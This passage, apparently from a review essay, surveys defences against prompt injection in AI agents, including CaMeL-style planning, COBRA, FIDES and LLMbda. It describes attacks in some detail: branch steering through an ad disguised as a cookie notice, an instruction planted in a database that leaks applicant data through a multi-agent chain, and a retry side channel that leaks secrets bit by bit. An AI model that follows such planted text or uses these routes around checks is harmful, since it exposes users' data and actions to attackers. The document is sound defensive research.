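Two research groups with some members in common gave the planner no access to the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a privileged model write the whole plan in advance. The plan therefore needs a branch for each possibility, such as whether a browser is open or a cookie notice covers the page. A quarantined model processes the screen and identifies which case applies. Plans for screen work averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for AgentDojo plans.

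The paper's headline result is that the protected agent retained up to 57% of a leading model's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 automatically scored tasks without protection. With protection, it completed 62 of those within five attempts but only 31 on the first. On a first attempt, the small open model UI-TARS completed 15.0% of the automatically scorable tasks with protection, compared with about 17.7% without it. Its apparent 19% improvement with protection is based on comparing three attempts with what seems to have been one, and on counting as successes 30 tasks that software can't score.

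Protected agents also use more tokens, the pieces of text that language model companies usually charge for. The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many as an unprotected agent. A FIDES version completed about as many tasks but used 29.6 times as many, because it resends the full history to the planner at every step.

A blind planner can't receive new instructions, but an attacker can still influence which branch of the plan the agent takes, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In their example, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The plan says to close any cookie notice, so the agent clicks on the advertisement and lands on the attacker's website. They tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and using a second model as a check, but attacks got past both. The second model received the same misleading screen as the first.

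Zingrillo and colleagues designed COBRA to deal with branch steering. Before the agent sees the screen, COBRA attaches limits to every branch of the plan, such as which sites it may contact and what values it may send. Software outside the model then checks each web request and tool call against those limits. The agent may still click a fake cookie notice, but the resulting request fails if that branch doesn't allow the site.

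On the team's own benchmark of 101 tasks, branch steering and related attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent, 89.5% against the earlier two-model design and never against COBRA. The benchmark counts an attack as successful when it breaks the limits that apply at that moment, and COBRA is designed to enforce those limits, so its result is less surprising than it looks. It shows that the enforcement works, but not that the limits rule out everything harmful. Of 1,312 attacks from four other benchmarks, 23 were beyond what COBRA could check, including 13 in which a malicious tool received a normal request and did something else with it.

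The next table shows how many of 361 computer tasks each setup completed within five attempts.

| Model | Ordinary agent | With COBRA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 184 (51.0%) | 140 (38.8%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 152 (42.1%) | 92 (25.5%) |
| UI-TARS, with GPT-5 as the planner under COBRA | 85 (23.5%) | 133 (36.8%) |

The last row isn't a fair comparison, because the protected agent had a much stronger planner. But using the expensive model only to write the plan made the protected agent cheaper, at $0.33 per task compared with $0.63 when Sonnet 5 did both jobs. For Sonnet 5, the effect of protection varied a lot by program. Completed tasks fell from 35 to 14 in a spreadsheet but rose from 14 to 18 in a code editor. Perhaps it is harder to plan edits to a spreadsheet without seeing what it contains.

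### What the guarantees cover

The guarantees are narrower than "secure against prompt injection" suggests. Control-flow integrity covers which tools the agent can call, in what order and under what conditions. It doesn't cover the values that go into those calls or whether what the agent reports is true. Data-flow policies also stop values with certain labels from reaching certain actions. Both guarantees depend on the user's request, the tool descriptions and the labels being trustworthy. FIDES's guarantee therefore wouldn't cover the coding agent that found hidden instructions in the description of a tool for adding numbers. COBRA covers part of this case by requiring new approval whenever an approved description changes.

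Costa and colleagues prove that their method can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be two states of the stored data that differ only in their secrets, and let $g$ be the effect of one particular sequence of steps. Explicit secrecy requires that the public part of the result is the same in both cases:

$$g(d_1) =_{\text{public}} g(d_2)$$

The equation holds the sequence of steps fixed, so it doesn't cover what an outsider can learn from the agent's choice of steps. Suppose an agent books an appointment with a specialist only if a medical test is positive. The booking may contain no secret data, yet anyone who sees it can guess the result. Noninterference would prevent this leak, but Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive because an agent that had read anything secret could then use hardly any tools with publicly visible effects.

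CaMeL has no comparable proof, and Garby and colleagues found two gaps in its tracking. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when a step that depends on a secret changes it, but not when the program skips that step, even though the unchanged value can also reveal the secret. The other gap is in the ordinary code that lets CaMeL try again after a policy blocks a program. Whether a block occurs can reveal one bit, and nothing limits the number of attempts. Twenty bits are enough to identify one bank balance among about a million. An attacker would presumably need some influence over the program first, so this is more a flaw in the guarantee than an easy attack.

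Their own system, LLMbda, is a small programming language for agents with a computer-checked proof of noninterference. The proof covers every program in the language, including agents that write and run code, but not what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes. On the AgentDojo banking tasks, an agent written in LLMbda resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks. The two successful attacks don't necessarily contradict the proof, because it guarantees only that the labels hold and the policy may still allow some harmful payments.

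Guarantees for single agents can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL without data policies. A coordinator asked a database agent for information on job applicants, then asked a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. Somebody had planted an instruction in the database. The first two agents handled it as data, but the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The notification agent also sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

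To fix this, the team sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with separate channels. The small gap between the last two rates suggests that few of the benchmark's attacks exploit this weakness, though an attacker who knew about it could.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

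A plan written in advance works only if the planner can foresee what might be needed. Costa and colleagues sorted the AgentDojo tasks by whether the sequence of actions depends on data the agent has yet to read. They found that it does in 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks, but in 43.8% of the banking tasks and 42.9% of the Slack tasks. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it. A policy against obeying untrusted text has to block such a task, because the user has asked the agent to do what an attacker also wants, which is to follow instructions in a file.

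An agent can sometimes complete a task without reading the untrusted data. In one banking task, the user wanted her password changed if there was a suspicious transaction. FIDES showed the planner the trusted amounts and dates but hid the untrusted descriptions. The planner noticed an unusually large amount and changed the password without opening the description, so it broke no rule. Relying on amounts would have missed a small fraudulent payment that looked suspicious only from its description.

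All of these systems can still accept false information in the right format, such as a wrong price. If a shop's checkout request contains only product codes, COBRA has to read the total from the screen, where it may confuse the shop's price with one in an advertisement. Label rules can't stop a distorted summary either, because the user asked to see a summary.

### Policies and exceptions

Somebody also has to write the policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about any system that expects ordinary users to think about them. More detailed rules can permit more useful work, but *SPA* (2026) points out that the guarantee then depends on every tool's policy being correct and complete. CaMeL also applies its rules to each call as it happens, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026), so a rule that allows any payment under $50 might allow ten in a row.

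Agents tend to become more restricted as they work, because the labels on the data they read accumulate. Language models make this worse because it is hard to tell which part of the input influenced which part of the output, so a summary of ten emails normally inherits the restrictions of all ten. *APPA* (2026) describes how an agent that only adds restrictions ends up with nothing useful it is still allowed to do. It proposes letting the agent inspect untrusted data in a separate context, so that the restrictions don't spread to the main one.

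Designers can also allow exceptions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) distinguishes endorsement, which lets the agent treat untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose, from declassification, which releases secret data. In Bob's case, the user could endorse his address after comparing it with an old email. A narrow exception is safer than a broad one. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) mentions a system that separates permission to trust data from approval of an action. Under such a system, confirming Bob's address wouldn't also approve whatever the agent wants to send him.

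When a person has to approve exceptions, security depends on that person's judgment. If CaMeL stops a document from going to an unknown address and asks the user for approval, she may approve it as carelessly as most of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment did. Still, CaMeL's prompt can be more informative than an ordinary permission prompt. CaMeL records that the address came from a file other people can edit, and the prompt could include this. CaMeL also needs to ask only when an action violates a policy, so users have fewer chances to get into the habit of clicking yes.

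### How much autonomy these designs allow

In an ordinary agent, a longer task gives planted text more decisions to influence. CaMeL's planner never reads that text, so the text can't add steps to the program however many pages the agent opens. Each page can still supply a false value, so the risk of a wrong price or address grows with the amount of reading. But the program and the policies limit the harm a false value can do.

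This makes it possible to reduce supervision on tasks that the user can specify in advance. For the dot that prepares a refund request when a television gets cheaper, a privileged model could write the program before anyone opens the shop's page. The program would read the price, compare it with what the user paid, and prepare a request if the price is lower. A page with a false price could trigger an unnecessary request, but it couldn't make the dot buy something or send the user's mail to a stranger. Strict noninterference would rule this task out, but letting the price on the page determine one branch allows it at a small and predictable risk.

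The designs help much less when the agent has to find out for itself what needs doing. If a user asks it to deal with everything in her inbox, her trusted request gives almost no information about which actions are right, and the agent has to learn the rest from the emails. The designer can offer a short list of responses, such as scheduling a meeting or forwarding a message, and let the content of the emails determine which one the agent uses. Each addition to the list makes the agent more useful but gives strangers one more action to trigger. Better planners can foresee more cases, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the downside of their protection tended to shrink as models became more capable. But no planner can foresee a request that exists only in an unread email, so the agent has to ignore it, ask the user, or let a stranger's text influence what it does.
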